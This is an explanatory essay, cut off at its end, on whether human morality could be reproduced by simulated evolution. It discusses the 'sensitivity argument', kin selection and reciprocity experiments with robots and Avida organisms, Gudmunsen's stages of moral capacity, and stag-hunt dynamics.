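# Can evolved human morality be reproduced in artificial systems when its origins are poorly understood?

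## The proposal to evolve moral machines and the argument against it

An artificial moral agent is an artificial system that can recognise moral considerations and act on them. A home-care robot would qualify if it kept a patient's secret from a visiting relative because it recognised that the patient had the right to decide whether to share it, but a car that brakes because a sensor tripped does not. Philosophers disagree about what else a system needs to qualify. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, requires it to respond to moral reasons about as well as an average human does and to be responsible for its actions. Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005), in *Artificial Morality*, set the more modest goal of machines that act as if they were moral agents. People also disagree about whether to build such machines. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reviewed the arguments on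 both sides and concluded in favour of building them.

One proposal for building moral machines is to let morality evolve inside a computer, roughly as it evolved in humans. In simulated evolution, a program copies a population of agents with variation, and those that score or survive better leave more copies. This requires agents that differ from one another (variation), offspring that resemble their parents (inheritance), and differences that affect how many offspring an agent leaves (selection). An agent's fitness is the number of offspring it can expect to leave, relative to the others in its population. When all three conditions are met, traits that raise fitness tend to spread, whether or not a programmer thought of them.

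In *Evolutionary Ethics in Agent Societies*, Spronck and Berendsen (2009) simulated 200 agents on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, a few of which held food. Each agent lost ten units of health a round, regained up to twenty by eating, and died when its health ran out or when it had lived 100 rounds. It carried five to seven rules that paired a condition (for example, the closest agent is young and its own health is low) with one of four actions: wander, forage, steal health from a neighbour, or share a quarter of its own health with one. A child inherited each part of its rules from one parent or the other at random, with a 2% chance that a mutation altered them. An agent could mate once it had lived 18 rounds and held 50 units of health, so rules that kept their owner fed were passed on. There was no other selection, such as scoring agents on their conduct. Each run lasted 20,000 rounds. In the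 last 5,000, averaged over 20 runs, foraging made up about 54% of actions and stealing about 46%. Sharing made up 0.2%, which Spronck and Berendsen attributed to stray mutation.

### Three things a designer might want to reproduce

Spronck and Berendsen say that a "moral sense" evolves in their world, by which they mean the average of the agents' actions, sorted into categories such as egoism and altruism. This is a legitimate thing to study, but people also use "evolving morality" to mean other things, and much of the disagreement over the proposal depends on which meaning is intended.

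Cooperative behaviour is behaviour that benefits others, whether or not the actor loses anything by it and whatever thought or feeling causes it. An agent that gives food to a hungry neighbour cooperates, even if it does so by reflex. Moral capacity is the ability to judge actions by norms, to be moved by those judgements and to apply the norms to new cases. An agent has this capacity if it judges an unfamiliar way of dividing food to be unfair and, for that reason, hands back part of its own oversized portion. Moral content is what a morality requires, permits and forbids, and whose interests it counts. The ban on killing one's brother is an example.

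William FitzPatrick's survey, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, treats sympathy and altruism without moral judgement as only "proto-morality". Honeybees, for example, share food with the hive but, as far as anyone can tell, make no moral judgements. The survey adds that the capacity for moral judgement and the content of those judgements may have separate origins. Two people can have the same capacity and hold opposite views about what is forbidden. Natural selection could have produced the capacity while people arrived at the content by reasoning, much as they arrived at physics. Or the capacity could be a by-product of general intelligence, while old emotional dispositions, such as a bias towards kin, shaped the content. Evidence about how one arose therefore settles little about the origin of the other.

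### From programming morality to breeding it

The idea of evolving an artificial mind is about as old as the idea of programming one. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it. He compared the search for a good child machine to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection, and expected the experimenter to be quicker. Turing was writing about intelligence, and philosophers took another half-century to set out the options for machine morality.

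Allen, Varner and Zinser did so in "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent" (2000). They distinguished attempts to program an explicit ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's, from attempts to model moral agents through built-in character traits, learning or evolution. Colin Allen was not an ethicist. He recalled in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010) that he had worked mostly on animal cognition when an artificial intelligence journal invited him to write an article, and that he first took his ideas to Gary Varner, an ethicist.

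The 2005 paper by Allen and colleagues named the approaches top-down, bottom-up and hybrid, and these names are still used. A top-down approach turns an ethical theory into instructions. For example, a utilitarian programmer might write a rule that an agent must share food whenever its neighbour would gain more than the agent would lose. A bottom-up approach lets suitable conduct emerge through learning or selection, with no theory written into the agent. Hybrids combine the two. Evolution is one of several bottom-up methods, so an objection to evolving morality does not apply to machine learning or top-down programming.

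Wallach (2007) connected the bottom-up approach with human evolution. He suggested that if evolution has hardwired some of our moral propensities, we may be able to "re-evolve" them in artificial life, the field that builds simulated or synthetic organisms to study living and evolving systems. He had doubts from the start, because evolving any complex agent in a computer is difficult and it is hard to see how a programmer would specify survival of the "most moral". He also remarked that computers might have an advantage over people in lacking base motives like greed, but qualified this by adding that greed may be essential to evolution.

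Those two worries leave the designer with an awkward choice. If agents are scored for being moral, someone has to define "moral" for the scoring program, which brings back the ethical theory that the bottom-up approach was meant to avoid. If agents are selected for survival instead, the behavior that survives may not be moral. Spronck and Berendsen selected for survival, and theft made up nearly half of the surviving behavior in their basic world.

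Nick Bostrom considered the proposal in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that greatly exceed human intelligence and how to give them acceptable values. He thought evolution was an unpromising method for two reasons, even though it has produced creatures with human values at least once. First, a powerful search can find a design that meets the formal criterion for success but misses what the designers meant by it. Second, a simulation that creates and discards large numbers of human-like minds may do great wrong to those minds. Designers would face both problems even if they had a complete record of human evolution.

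Gudmunsen gives the most developed recent defence of the proposal, arguing that organisms evolving open-endedly in a rich artificial world are the best candidates for artificial moral agency.

### The sensitivity argument

The objection that does depend on the human past has a precursor in Darwin. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he argued that any animal with marked social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed about as far as ours, but that this conscience need not be the same as ours. If people grew up under exactly the conditions of hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", as worker bees kill the drones, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. These imagined people cooperate and have a working conscience, but its content differs from ours because their conditions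 of life were different.

The argument built on this thought, the sensitivity argument for short, runs as follows.

1. What morality a population evolves, if it evolves one at all, depends on the conditions under which it evolves.
2. Nobody knows the conditions under which human morality evolved well enough to reproduce them.
3. So nobody can rely on a simulation to yield human-like morality.
4. So designers who want human-like morality in a machine should not depend on simulated evolution to get it.

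No single author seems to state the whole argument. Darwin supplies the dependence premise (step 1) for moral content. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) gives a hopeful version of the same thought, that machines could come to share our values naturally if their evolution turns out "relevantly similar" to ours. She uses "evolution" loosely, to include absorbing human data, training by developers and later self-modification. But if the sensitivity argument is right, we cannot knowingly meet her condition. Gudmunsen comes closest to stating the rest of the argument. He grants the ignorance premise (step 2) for what he calls conceptual capacities, the ability to represent moral reasons in language and reason about them, and concludes that a designer should not count on evolving those. He does not extend this conclusion to cooperation. Bostrom gives advice much like step 4, but on separate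 grounds.

The argument's premises do not establish step 3. Let H be all the sets of conditions from which a population would usually arrive at human-like morality, and let K be all the sets of conditions that fit what researchers know about the human past. A designer who wants to repeat human evolution has to pick from K. The dependence premise implies that some sets of conditions fall outside H, and the ignorance premise implies that K contains more than one candidate. Both can be true while nearly all of K lies inside H, in which case the designer's ignorance does no harm because almost any guess consistent with the evidence would work. Step 3 follows only if much of K lies outside H, which means that the conditions researchers are unsure about must affect whether human-like morality usually develops.

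Spronck and Berendsen's experiments show why we have to check case by case whether an unknown condition matters. They varied the food supply, the number of agents, the agents' starting health and the size of the world, and sharing never took hold, so someone could have predicted that outcome without knowing any of those quantities. Other settings mattered a great deal. When the experimenters made children too weak to survive without their parents' help, all 20 societies died out within 150 rounds. When they also removed stealing and began with 900 agents, 20 societies out of 2,000 survived, and in those 20 sharing rose to about 15% of actions. Memory of past dealings did not increase sharing. A permanent good reputation for anyone who had shared even once brought sharing to just under 4%, but the spread between runs was larger than that average, so I would not rely on this figure.

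For cooperative behaviour, the dependence premise has to mean that a plausible change of setting can determine whether agents share food at all, and these results support this for one simple world. The ignorance premise matters much less here. A designer who only wants agents that share food doesn't need to know about the human past, because any conditions that produce sharing will do, and nature offers plenty of cases to learn from. Gudmunsen considers the objection that cooperation might be peculiar to Earth and replies that insects, fish, mammals, reptiles and even some bacteria cooperate. The argument is therefore weak when the goal is cooperation, unless the designer wants a specifically human form of it.

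Moral capacity is a harder case. The dependence premise now has to mean that creatures come to judge a division of food unfair, and to act on that judgement, only under rather special conditions. The ignorance premise has to mean that we can't say which conditions those were. Gudmunsen's reason is that conceptual language has evolved only once, so there is "only one data point", and nobody can isolate the effect of any one condition. His candidates include a more variable climate, larger groups, more demanding child-rearing and competition between groups, and rival accounts of human moral evolution differ on how much each mattered. With a single case, we also can't tell whether the right conditions are rare or whether they are common and the step is improbable. He notes that other species lived through the same environmental changes without taking that step.

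If Darwin was right that social instincts plus enough intellect produce a conscience, the special conditions behind human morality are those that produced human intelligence. The by-product view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests the same. On either account, a designer who can supply intelligence by other means doesn't need to recreate those conditions. I think the main crux for this target is whether moral capacity had to be selected for in its own right.

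For moral content, the dependence premise has to mean that creatures with the capacity for morality would still have different duties if they lived in different conditions. The ignorance premise has to mean that we don't know which circumstances produced, for instance, our ban on killing a brother. Those circumstances include cultural history, since moral codes differ widely between societies whose members share nearly all of their genetic past. The argument looks strongest when applied to moral content, but there are two serious replies to it.

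One argument relies on convergence, the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages. Sharks and dolphins both have streamlined bodies, and Sekatskaya suggests that some norms may recur in the same way because any society of cooperating agents needs them. Her example is a rule against killing members of one's own group, without which a social species risks extinction. Darwin's bees are a difficult case for that example because they are among the most social animals, yet the workers kill their brothers every year. A rule like "do not kill group members whom the group still needs" may well be universal, but it leaves open who is protected, which is a large part of moral content.

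The other reply is that evolution may not determine the content of morality at all. If there are moral truths and intelligent beings can discover them, then belief in equal human dignity might come more from insight than from evolution, a possibility that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry takes seriously. Sekatskaya compares this to mathematics, where a human, a machine and an extraterrestrial would all accept the same proof. On this view, the dependence premise fails for any part of morality that reasoning can discover. But the reply assumes that moral truths exist, which is contested, and even someone who accepts this has to explain how an evolved agent would come to care about them.

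### Explaining a morality and justifying it

Step 3 concerns human-like morality, not correct morality. The literature on evolutionary ethics has a standard distinction between the two. Descriptive evolutionary ethics uses evolutionary theory to explain how moral capacities, feelings and behaviour arose, while prescriptive evolutionary ethics uses it to justify or undermine claims about what is right. (A third branch, evolutionary metaethics, is about what evolution implies about whether there are moral truths.) Sekatskaya, however, uses "prescriptive" for the view that our moral values result from our evolutionary history, which would usually be classed as a descriptive claim.

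A prescriptive morality does not follow simply from a descriptive one. Gudmunsen gives the example of a parent's inclination to abandon a child in desperate circumstances, which might well evolve if it raised the parent's chances of reproducing. That would not make it right. The same holds in a simulation. Both sharing and stealing evolved in Spronck and Berendsen's simulated societies. The researchers judged which societies were more ethical by a classification they had adopted before the first run, based on whether an action helps or harms the individual and the society.

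The sensitivity argument is therefore descriptive through step 3. If it succeeds, it shows that a simulation may well produce a morality that differs from ours, which could be worse or better. Some people would welcome a different result. Gudmunsen, for example, wants artificial moral agents largely because they might have values of their own and so expose human bias. An exact copy of human moral content would disappoint him, so step 4 gives him no reason to stop.

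A perfect copy of human morality would also be a problem because it would include the parts that people regret. An essay in This View of Life (2018) argues that a moral artificial intelligence should have very different goals from the average human's, and should work to limit suffering and increase well-being, whereas human judgement often follows disgust, guilt or loyalty to tradition. The essay concedes that this is difficult because the people choosing those better goals would have only their own evolved moral intuitions to guide them.

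## How simulated evolution produces cooperation and altruism

Whether an unknown condition matters depends on how a simulation turns conditions into behaviour. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) evolved small wheeled robots that gather food. The robots exist as hardware, but running hundreds of generations of them would be impractical, so the evolution took place in a simulation of their physics.

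### One generation, step by step

1. The program builds the robots. Each has a genome of 33 numbers between 0 and 255, which set the strengths of the connections in a small neural network. The network takes in readings from six sensors and gives out three signals. Two drive the wheels, and the third settles whether the robot keeps the food it gathers or shares it. In the first generation all the numbers are random.
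2. The robots interact. There are 1,600 of them in groups of eight, and each group gets ten one-minute trials in an arena 50 cm square with eight items of food. A robot gathers an item by pushing it to a target strip along the arena's one white wall.
3. The program turns the results into scores. An item that a robot keeps earns it *c* points. An item that it shares earns it nothing, and the seven others split *b* points equally.
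4. The program draws parents at random, with odds proportional to their scores. A robot with twice the average score has twice the average chance at each draw.
5. The program copies the parents' genomes imperfectly. Once in 200 times it swaps sections between two genomes, and it flips each binary digit with a probability of 0.005, which alters one or two of the 33 numbers in a typical copy. The copies supply the next generation, and the cycle starts again.

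Only the 33 numbers evolved. The researchers chose everything else in advance: the sensors, the layout of the network, the arena, the mutation rate, the scoring formula, the values of *b* and *c*, and which robots were grouped together. They also built in the ability to share by giving it its own output, so the robots evolved only how often they shared.

### Helping relatives

Altruism, in the biological sense, is cooperative behaviour that lowers the actor's own fitness. It requires no kind intention. It is a puzzle because a gene that leaves its carriers with fewer offspring ought to disappear. The biologist William Hamilton published the standard solution in 1964. A gene can also spread by making its carriers help other carriers, and relatives are likely to be carriers. Altruism towards relatives (kin selection is the name for the process) spreads when

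*rb* > *c*

where *c* stands for the altruist's loss of fitness, *b* for the recipient's gain, and *r* for how closely the two are related. Relatedness measures how much likelier the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the altruist's gene. It is 0 for strangers, 1/8 for cousins, 1/2 for full siblings and 1 for clones.

Suppose an animal can give up one offspring (*c* = 1) so that a relative has three more (*b* = 3). If the relative is a full sibling, *rb* is 1.5, which is more than *c*, so altruism spreads. If the relative is a cousin, *rb* is only 0.375, and altruism does not spread because the gene loses more copies through the altruist than it gains through the cousin. The break-even point is a relatedness of *c*/*b*, here one third.

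Biologists find Hamilton's rule hard to test on animals because they can seldom measure costs and benefits in offspring. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams, 2014) tests it on a bird whose helpers care for other birds' young, which somewhat reduces their own chance of survival, and notes that hardly anyone had tested the rule on vertebrates that breed cooperatively. Waibel and colleagues could set the costs and benefits for their robots, and they controlled relatedness by cloning. Eight copies of one robot made a group with *r* = 1, seven copies and one outsider gave about 0.75, and so on down to groups of unrelated robots. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit and evolved 20 separate populations for each combination over 500 generations.

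The robots began by sharing about half of what they gathered. When relatedness was greater than *c*/*b*, they evolved to share nearly everything, and when it was smaller, they evolved to share almost nothing. In every case, the switch occurred where Hamilton's rule predicted. When relatedness equaled *c*/*b*, selection favored neither more nor less sharing. Average sharing stayed near one half, but individual populations drifted to very different levels.

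This test was fairly demanding because derivations of the rule usually assume that mutations have small effects and that genes act independently, and neither was true of these robots. In one set of checks, about 40% of mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter, and in nearly 60% of cases the effect of one mutation depended on another gene. The rule still predicted the outcome. But the test was made easier by the fact that a shared item was always worth *b*, however many others were sharing, while in nature the value of help often depends on who else is helping.

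Only cooperative behaviour evolved in these robots. They could not remember past interactions or distinguish clones from strangers, and their behaviour does not require them to judge that keeping food is unfair.

*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes another experiment by the same three researchers, in which the robots had no dedicated output for helping. Groups of ten robots encountered small tokens, which one robot could push, and large tokens, which took at least two. A small token earned a point for its pusher alone, and a large one earned a point for everyone in the group. According to the review *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, while related robots evolved to push the large ones together. This is better evidence that selection can build a helpful act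 out of simpler movements, although the designers still chose a task that rewarded pushing together.

### Repayment and reputation

Agents can also benefit from helping non-relatives. In direct reciprocity, an agent helps a partner who is likely to return the favour. In indirect reciprocity, an agent that helps earns a good reputation, which leads others to help it. In the simplest models, cooperation can evolve through either mechanism under a condition of the same form as Hamilton's rule, with a different quantity in place of relatedness.

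For direct reciprocity the quantity is *w*, the probability that two agents who have just met will meet again. Suppose reciprocators start by helping and stop for good once a partner refuses. Two of them each gain *b* − *c* at every meeting, and they can expect 1/(1 − *w*) meetings, so each earns (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) altogether. A cheat who never helps gets *b* at the first meeting and nothing afterwards. Reciprocators therefore do better than the cheat when (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which simplifies to

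*wb* > *c*.

With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, *w* has to exceed one third. If *w* is one half, two reciprocators playing each other earn 4 each, while a cheat playing a reciprocator earns 3.

For indirect reciprocity the quantity is *q*, the probability that an agent knows the reputation of whoever it meets. Suppose agents help everyone except those they know to be cheats, and that each agent gives help and receives it equally often. An honest agent then earns *b* − *c* per round of giving and receiving. A cheat pays nothing but gets help only from agents who have not heard about it, which is worth (1 − *q*)*b*. Honesty pays better when

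*qb* > *c*.

With the same benefit and cost, agents must know a partner's record more than a third of the time. This assumes that reputations are accurate and that no agent loses its good reputation by refusing to help a cheat.

When these conditions hold, established reciprocators can withstand a few cheats. Reciprocity is harder to start, because a lone reciprocator among cheats loses *c* on its first favour to each of them and gets nothing back.

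Reciprocity also requires abilities, such as memory, that kin selection does not. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* began with 100 simulated robots that could perceive their surroundings but remember nothing. It ran ten simulations in which each robot's partner was a clone and ten in which partners were random, each for 500 generations. Helping rose to a high rate between clones. With random partners, the robots became efficient foragers that helped less often than they would have by accident. Because the robots could not remember favours, they could not repay them, so relatedness was the only one of these three routes open to them.

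### Donations between digital organisms

Waibel and colleagues wrote the formula that set how many offspring a given amount of food produced. By contrast, the organisms in Avida, a widely used artificial-life platform, are small computer programs that have to copy themselves, and those that copy faster take over the available space.

Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2010), in *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting*, filled a grid of 3,600 cells with identical organisms that could only reproduce. Each genome was a loop of 100 instructions. When two organisms finished copying themselves, the program recombined the copies, and each offspring took over a parent's cell or a neighbouring one, replacing any organism there. Every copied instruction had a 0.75% chance of changing into another. Extra energy let an organism run its instructions faster and so reproduce sooner.

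The researchers then added three instructions that could enter a genome only by mutation. One gave energy to a neighbouring parent or offspring, one gave it to a random neighbour, and one did nothing and served as a control. With each donation, the giver lost 5 units of energy and the receiver gained 50. Relatedness between parent and offspring is about one half, so if energy translates directly into fitness, *rb* is 25, which exceeds the giver's loss of 5, and Hamilton's rule predicts that giving to kin will spread.

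At the end of 50 runs, the simulated organisms had evolved to donate to kin nearly 100 times each, the most the program allowed. Their genomes held about eight copies of the kin-donation instruction on average, compared with 2.7 of the control instruction and 2.1 of the random-donation instruction. When the researchers removed the kin instruction, giving to random neighbours did worse than doing nothing, even though neighbours were often related.

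In another experiment in the series, Clune and colleagues tested a "green-beard gene", biologists' name for a gene that gives its carriers a visible sign and makes them help anyone else who has it. In principle this should work better than helping kin, since relatives only sometimes carry the gene. The researchers added an instruction that gave energy only to organisms which had the same instruction and had used it at least once. It fared badly because one donation was enough to qualify for everyone else's help, so organisms that gave more than the minimum lost out to those that gave just enough. When the researchers raised the qualifying number to 25, 50 and then 100, the number of donations rose to each new threshold and barely exceeded it. This result is more worrying for a designer than the earlier ones, because it is a small example of Bostrom's concern that a search will meet the formal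 criterion for success and miss what the designers wanted.

Giving to kin did not have this weakness. A mutant that gave less could exploit only its closest relatives. Once its descendants had replaced those relatives, they were left among others that gave as little as they did, and more generous families could outcompete them.

The Avida results, too, concern only cooperative behaviour. *Suicidal selection*, a later Avida study, shows that even extreme sacrifice can evolve in organisms this simple. Its single-celled organisms evolved programmed cell death that benefits their kin. The researchers had to decide how similar two organisms must be to count as kin. If the threshold was too loose, organisms without the gene collected the benefit, and if it was too strict, mutants that carried the gene could not spread. Nobody would say these organisms have a conscience, so the size of a sacrifice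 is a poor guide to whether it comes from a moral capacity.

### Why sharing stayed rare in the agent society

Agents hardly ever shared in Spronck and Berendsen's basic world. Spronck and Berendsen suggest that altruists lost health and got nothing back, while agents could live well enough without help. A bigger reason is probably that sharing produced no net gain in health. A donation in Avida turns 5 units into 50, but an agent that shared in this society gave up a quarter of its health, and the recipient gained exactly that amount. For altruism to spread under any of the three conditions, *r*, *w* or *q* would then have to be greater than 1, which is impossible. Sharing could be favoured only where a unit of health was worth more to the recipient than to the giver, for instance when the recipient was close to starving. Stealing brought in 25 units in one action, while a cell of food held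 at most 20.

The version with helpless children fits this explanation. A child started with 40 units, lost ten a round, and could eat no more than three a round for its first five rounds. A gift at that age might save its life, and the giver was often its parent, which would explain why sharing reached about 15% in the few societies that survived with stealing removed. Spronck and Berendsen also gave parents a built-in instinct to feed a child whenever none of their evolved rules applied. The societies survived, but the evolved rules produced sharing in less than 1% of actions, since the instinct already fed the children and so removed the pressure to evolve sharing.

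Agents had little opportunity to use memory for direct reciprocity because they lived for at most 100 rounds and moved around, so the same two seldom interacted again. But stealing was less common with memory, making up about 37% of actions compared with about 46% without it.

Reputation had a larger effect when Spronck and Berendsen gave any agent that stole even once a hostile reputation until it died. Stealing fell to about 20% of actions, and the agents evolved rules for stealing from hostile agents, many of which died before they were old enough to mate. These thefts resembled punishment, but the program assigned the reputations, and the punisher gained up to 25 units of health each time. The agents did not need to judge that theft was wrong, and many of the punishers were thieves with hostile reputations themselves. The agents' behaviour changed, but any moral content, such as the idea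 that a thief deserves worse treatment, came from the people who designed the reputation system.

### Gudmunsen's three stages

*Ethics and Artificial Life* mentions that artificial life can be used in ethics to model moral systems or to create artificial moral agents. The experiments above are models, but Gudmunsen wants to create agents, and he sees the Avida work on kin as a first step. He thinks it shows that artificial organisms undergo kin selection much as animals do, though he says they fall short of even the simplest animal morality. To describe what they still lack, he divides the abilities behind human moral conduct into three kinds and gives a typical animal for each.

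Biological capacities are inborn dispositions to help, such as those of bees. Most worker bees are sterile, and they feed the hive and die defending it. They do this rigidly, without reflection, and cannot adjust to an unfamiliar moral situation. Kin selection is the usual explanation, although some biologists doubt how well it accounts for social insects.

Psychological capacities add feelings and a grasp of what others want. Gudmunsen uses the example of chimpanzees, which react angrily to cheating and sympathetically to injury, and act on the aims of others as well as their own. They can also be torn between the two, as in a scene he borrows from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. A chimpanzee is about to strip the leaves from a branch and eat them when it notices an ally. It hesitates, then stiffly holds out a small bunch with its face turned away. Gudmunsen sees this as the beginning of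 "normative guidance", the ability to decide on principle between selfish and moral behaviour, though he grants that a chimpanzee may also restrain itself merely because it fears punishment. He thinks these abilities evolved in groups where alliances shifted, animals remembered one another, and a good reputation brought help (a form of indirect reciprocity).

Conceptual capacities depend on language, and on Earth probably only humans have them. Someone who believes that well-being is worth promoting, and that many animals are capable of it, can infer a duty towards those animals without being prompted by a feeling. People can also follow a moral rule while feeling nothing. Gudmunsen thinks that concepts mostly refine what the psychological capacities already supply, and that humans use all three kinds of capacity together.

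He counts even bees as responding to moral reasons, because people describe self-sacrifice in moral terms and most moral theories approve of it. This standard is generous, and Waibel's sharing robots seem to meet it too. The bee stage is only cooperative behaviour. The chimpanzee stage adds some parts of moral capacity, such as concern for others and self-restraint. Only the human stage clearly includes judging actions by norms and extending those norms to new cases, and none of the stages determines moral content.

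### The claim that a realistic simulation would be enough

Gudmunsen expects a sufficiently realistic simulation to pass through the first two stages unaided, in which case "we won't need to truly understand how it happens". This directly answers the ignorance premise of the sensitivity argument, since a designer who does not need to understand the process does not need to know the historical conditions either.

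Gudmunsen requires two kinds of realism. The environment must keep changing which organisms do best, for example through shifting temperatures or a division into land and sea, so that no strategy stays dominant permanently. The simulated physics must also be fine-grained enough for organisms to build new organs out of something like cells. Avida does not meet the second requirement, because its organisms can only recombine instructions from a fixed list, and no such list will produce an eye. Gudmunsen does not ask for a copy of the Earth, and he wants designers to interfere as little as possible.

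His argument for the first stage is that evolution often favors helping, as both game theory and the many cooperative species on Earth suggest. Within their limited scope, the experiments with robots and Avida support him, but they also show that evolution favors helping only when particular inequalities hold. How much of the first stage would emerge without a designer's effort therefore depends on how many worlds satisfy those inequalities.

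The second stage has much weaker support. No experiment described here produced anything like a chimpanzee's sympathy or hesitation, so the case rests on natural history. Gudmunsen argues that psychological capacities build on biological ones and that many animals have them. Following the philosopher Mark Rowlands, he lists elephants, gorillas, chimpanzees, monkeys, dogs and rats as the strongest candidates for moral emotion. But these are all mammals and may have inherited the basic capacities from a common ancestor, so they may not be six independent cases. Bees and ants have cooperated for tens of millions of years without, as far as anyone can tell, developing a chimpanzee's social understanding.

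Gudmunsen recognises part of this problem. He considers mental representation, the ability to picture such things as another animal's goals, a likely bottleneck and accepts that evolving it may take luck or a very specific environment. As a fallback, he suggests giving the organisms this ability at the start and letting their social behaviour evolve from there. That would make social behaviour more likely to evolve, but the designer would have to decide what the organisms can represent and might choose badly. He is reluctant to predict that either strategy will succeed, since both need a complex digital physics and a great deal of computing power.

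The phrase "realistic enough" also makes the claim untestable unless someone states in advance how much complexity should suffice. Gudmunsen describes the kinds of complexity but not the amounts, so if a simulation runs for years and produces only bees, a defender can always reply that it was not realistic enough.

Gudmunsen does not make the same claim for the third stage. Conceptual language has evolved only once, so he says the odds do not favour the designer. He still gives artificial organisms a significant chance of reaching human-level responsiveness to moral reasons, though a lower one than their chance of reaching the chimpanzee's level. He bases this estimate partly on the possibility of connecting an evolved "artificial chimp" to a language model, which would put the creature's reasoning into concepts, draw inferences from them and feed the results back as new reasons. He considers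 whether the assumptions built into human language would compromise the agent's independence, and replies that no human invents their own language either. That may answer the objection about independence, but human language comes with human moral concepts, so some of the hybrid's moral content would probably come from people rather than from its own evolution.

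## How far the result depends on starting conditions and chance

Gudmunsen expects that a realistic enough world would reach the chimpanzee stage unaided. For that to happen, evolution must reach much the same outcome from many different starting conditions. The dependence premise of the sensitivity argument implies that it often won't. Some models of cooperation are a good test of this premise because they are simple enough that one can work out where a population ends up from every possible starting point.

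### A hunt with two stable outcomes

In the stag hunt, a model from game theory, each hunter goes after either big game or small game. Two hunters who pursue big game together get *v* each, and one who tries it alone gets nothing. Hunters meet at random in a large population, and *x* is the share who hunt big game. A big-game hunter therefore meets another with probability *x* and gets *vx* on average, while a small-game hunter gets 3 whatever anyone else does.

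Replicator dynamics are equations in which a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the population average. The rate of change of *x* is *x* multiplied by the strategy's advantage over that average. The average here is *x*(*vx*) + (1 − *x*)3, and subtracting it from *vx* leaves (1 − *x*)(*vx* − 3). So

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*vx* − 3).

While both kinds of hunter exist, *x*(1 − *x*) is positive, so the sign of *vx* − 3 determines whether the share of big-game hunters rises or falls. Big-game hunting spreads if its share starts above 3/*v* and dies out if it starts below. This threshold separates two basins of attraction. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a population reaches a given end state.

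When *v* is 4, the threshold is 0.75, and when *v* is 6, it is 0.5. Suppose 60% of a population hunts big game at the start. With *v* at 4, these hunters get 2.4 on average, less than the 3 they would get from small game, and cooperation disappears. With *v* at 6, they get 3.6, and everyone ends up cooperating. A designer who misjudged the value of a shared kill by two units would therefore get the opposite outcome. A population that has given up big game also doesn't return to it, even though all its members would be better off hunting it together, because anyone who hunts it alone gets nothing.

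These equations describe a population so large that luck averages out. In a simulation with a few dozen hunters that starts near the threshold, a handful of accidental deaths could push the population to either side of it.

*Evolution and the Social Contract* (Skyrms, 2007) compares the stag hunt with two other games, using slightly different payoffs. The table shows what one player earns.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only you cooperate | Only your partner cooperates | Neither cooperates |
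|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Delight | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

He illustrates them with two men in a rowing boat, an example that goes back to David Hume. If each man has a pair of oars and a hot dinner is waiting across the lake, each will row whatever the other does (Prisoner's Delight). If they sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone turns the boat in circles, so rowing is worthwhile only if both row (the stag hunt). If each has a pair of oars but both are exhausted and could camp where they are, each would rather leave the rowing to the other (the Prisoner's Dilemma). With random pairing in a large population, cooperation takes over in the Prisoner's Delight and disappears in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The result depends on the starting mix only in the stag hunt.

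The same problem arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because many explanations of cooperation there turn it into a stag hunt. In an example from Skyrms, two players repeat the Dilemma, with a 0.6 chance of another round each time. Some players use Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, and the rest always defect. Over the whole game, two Tit for Tat players earn 7.5 each and two defectors earn 5 each. When a Tit for Tat player meets a defector, the Tit for Tat player earns 4 and the defector earns 7. Tit for Tat therefore spreads only if more than two thirds of the population already use it, and a population that starts evenly split ends with everyone defecting.

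Here the actor loses 1 by cooperating (*c*) and the partner gains 2 (*b*). With *w* at 0.6, *wb* is 1.2, which is greater than *c*, so the condition for direct reciprocity holds. Cooperation still dies out from two thirds of the possible starting mixes.

### Who meets whom

Skyrms argues that cooperation gets started through correlation, when cooperators meet one another more often than they would by chance. Relatedness is one source of correlation, and he describes others that need only a few cooperators to begin with. Mutants might share a signal that nobody else uses, cooperate with those who send it, and treat everyone else as the existing population does. Individuals might also learn which partners to seek out. In a stag hunt, cooperation can survive even if the correlation later fades, because nobody gains by defecting in a population of cooperators.

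Living among neighbours can also help cooperation, but the effect depends heavily on whom individuals interact with and whom they copy. In models where individuals copy successful others from a wider area than they interact in, a small clump of cooperators tends to grow. If they interact widely and copy only those close by, the same kind of model favours spite, which is behaviour that harms the actor in order to harm someone else more. One strain of the bacterium *E. coli* makes a poison that kills other strains but reduces its own reproduction. In a well-stirred beaker, a few poisoners can't do enough damage to make up for this reduction, so their rivals outbreed them. In a petri dish, where neighbours stay put, a clump of poisoners can take over.

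Even population size, which programmers often choose for convenience, can determine whether defection spreads. In one version of the Prisoner's Delight, cooperating always earns 0.1 more than defecting: 2.1 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 0.1 instead of 0 against a defector. Suppose one defector joins ten cooperators. The defector can't meet itself, so it always meets a cooperator and earns 2. Each cooperator meets the defector a tenth of the time and averages 1.9. Defection therefore spreads, even though every individual would do better to cooperate. With a hundred cooperators instead of ten, it would not spread.

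### Whether cooperation pays everywhere

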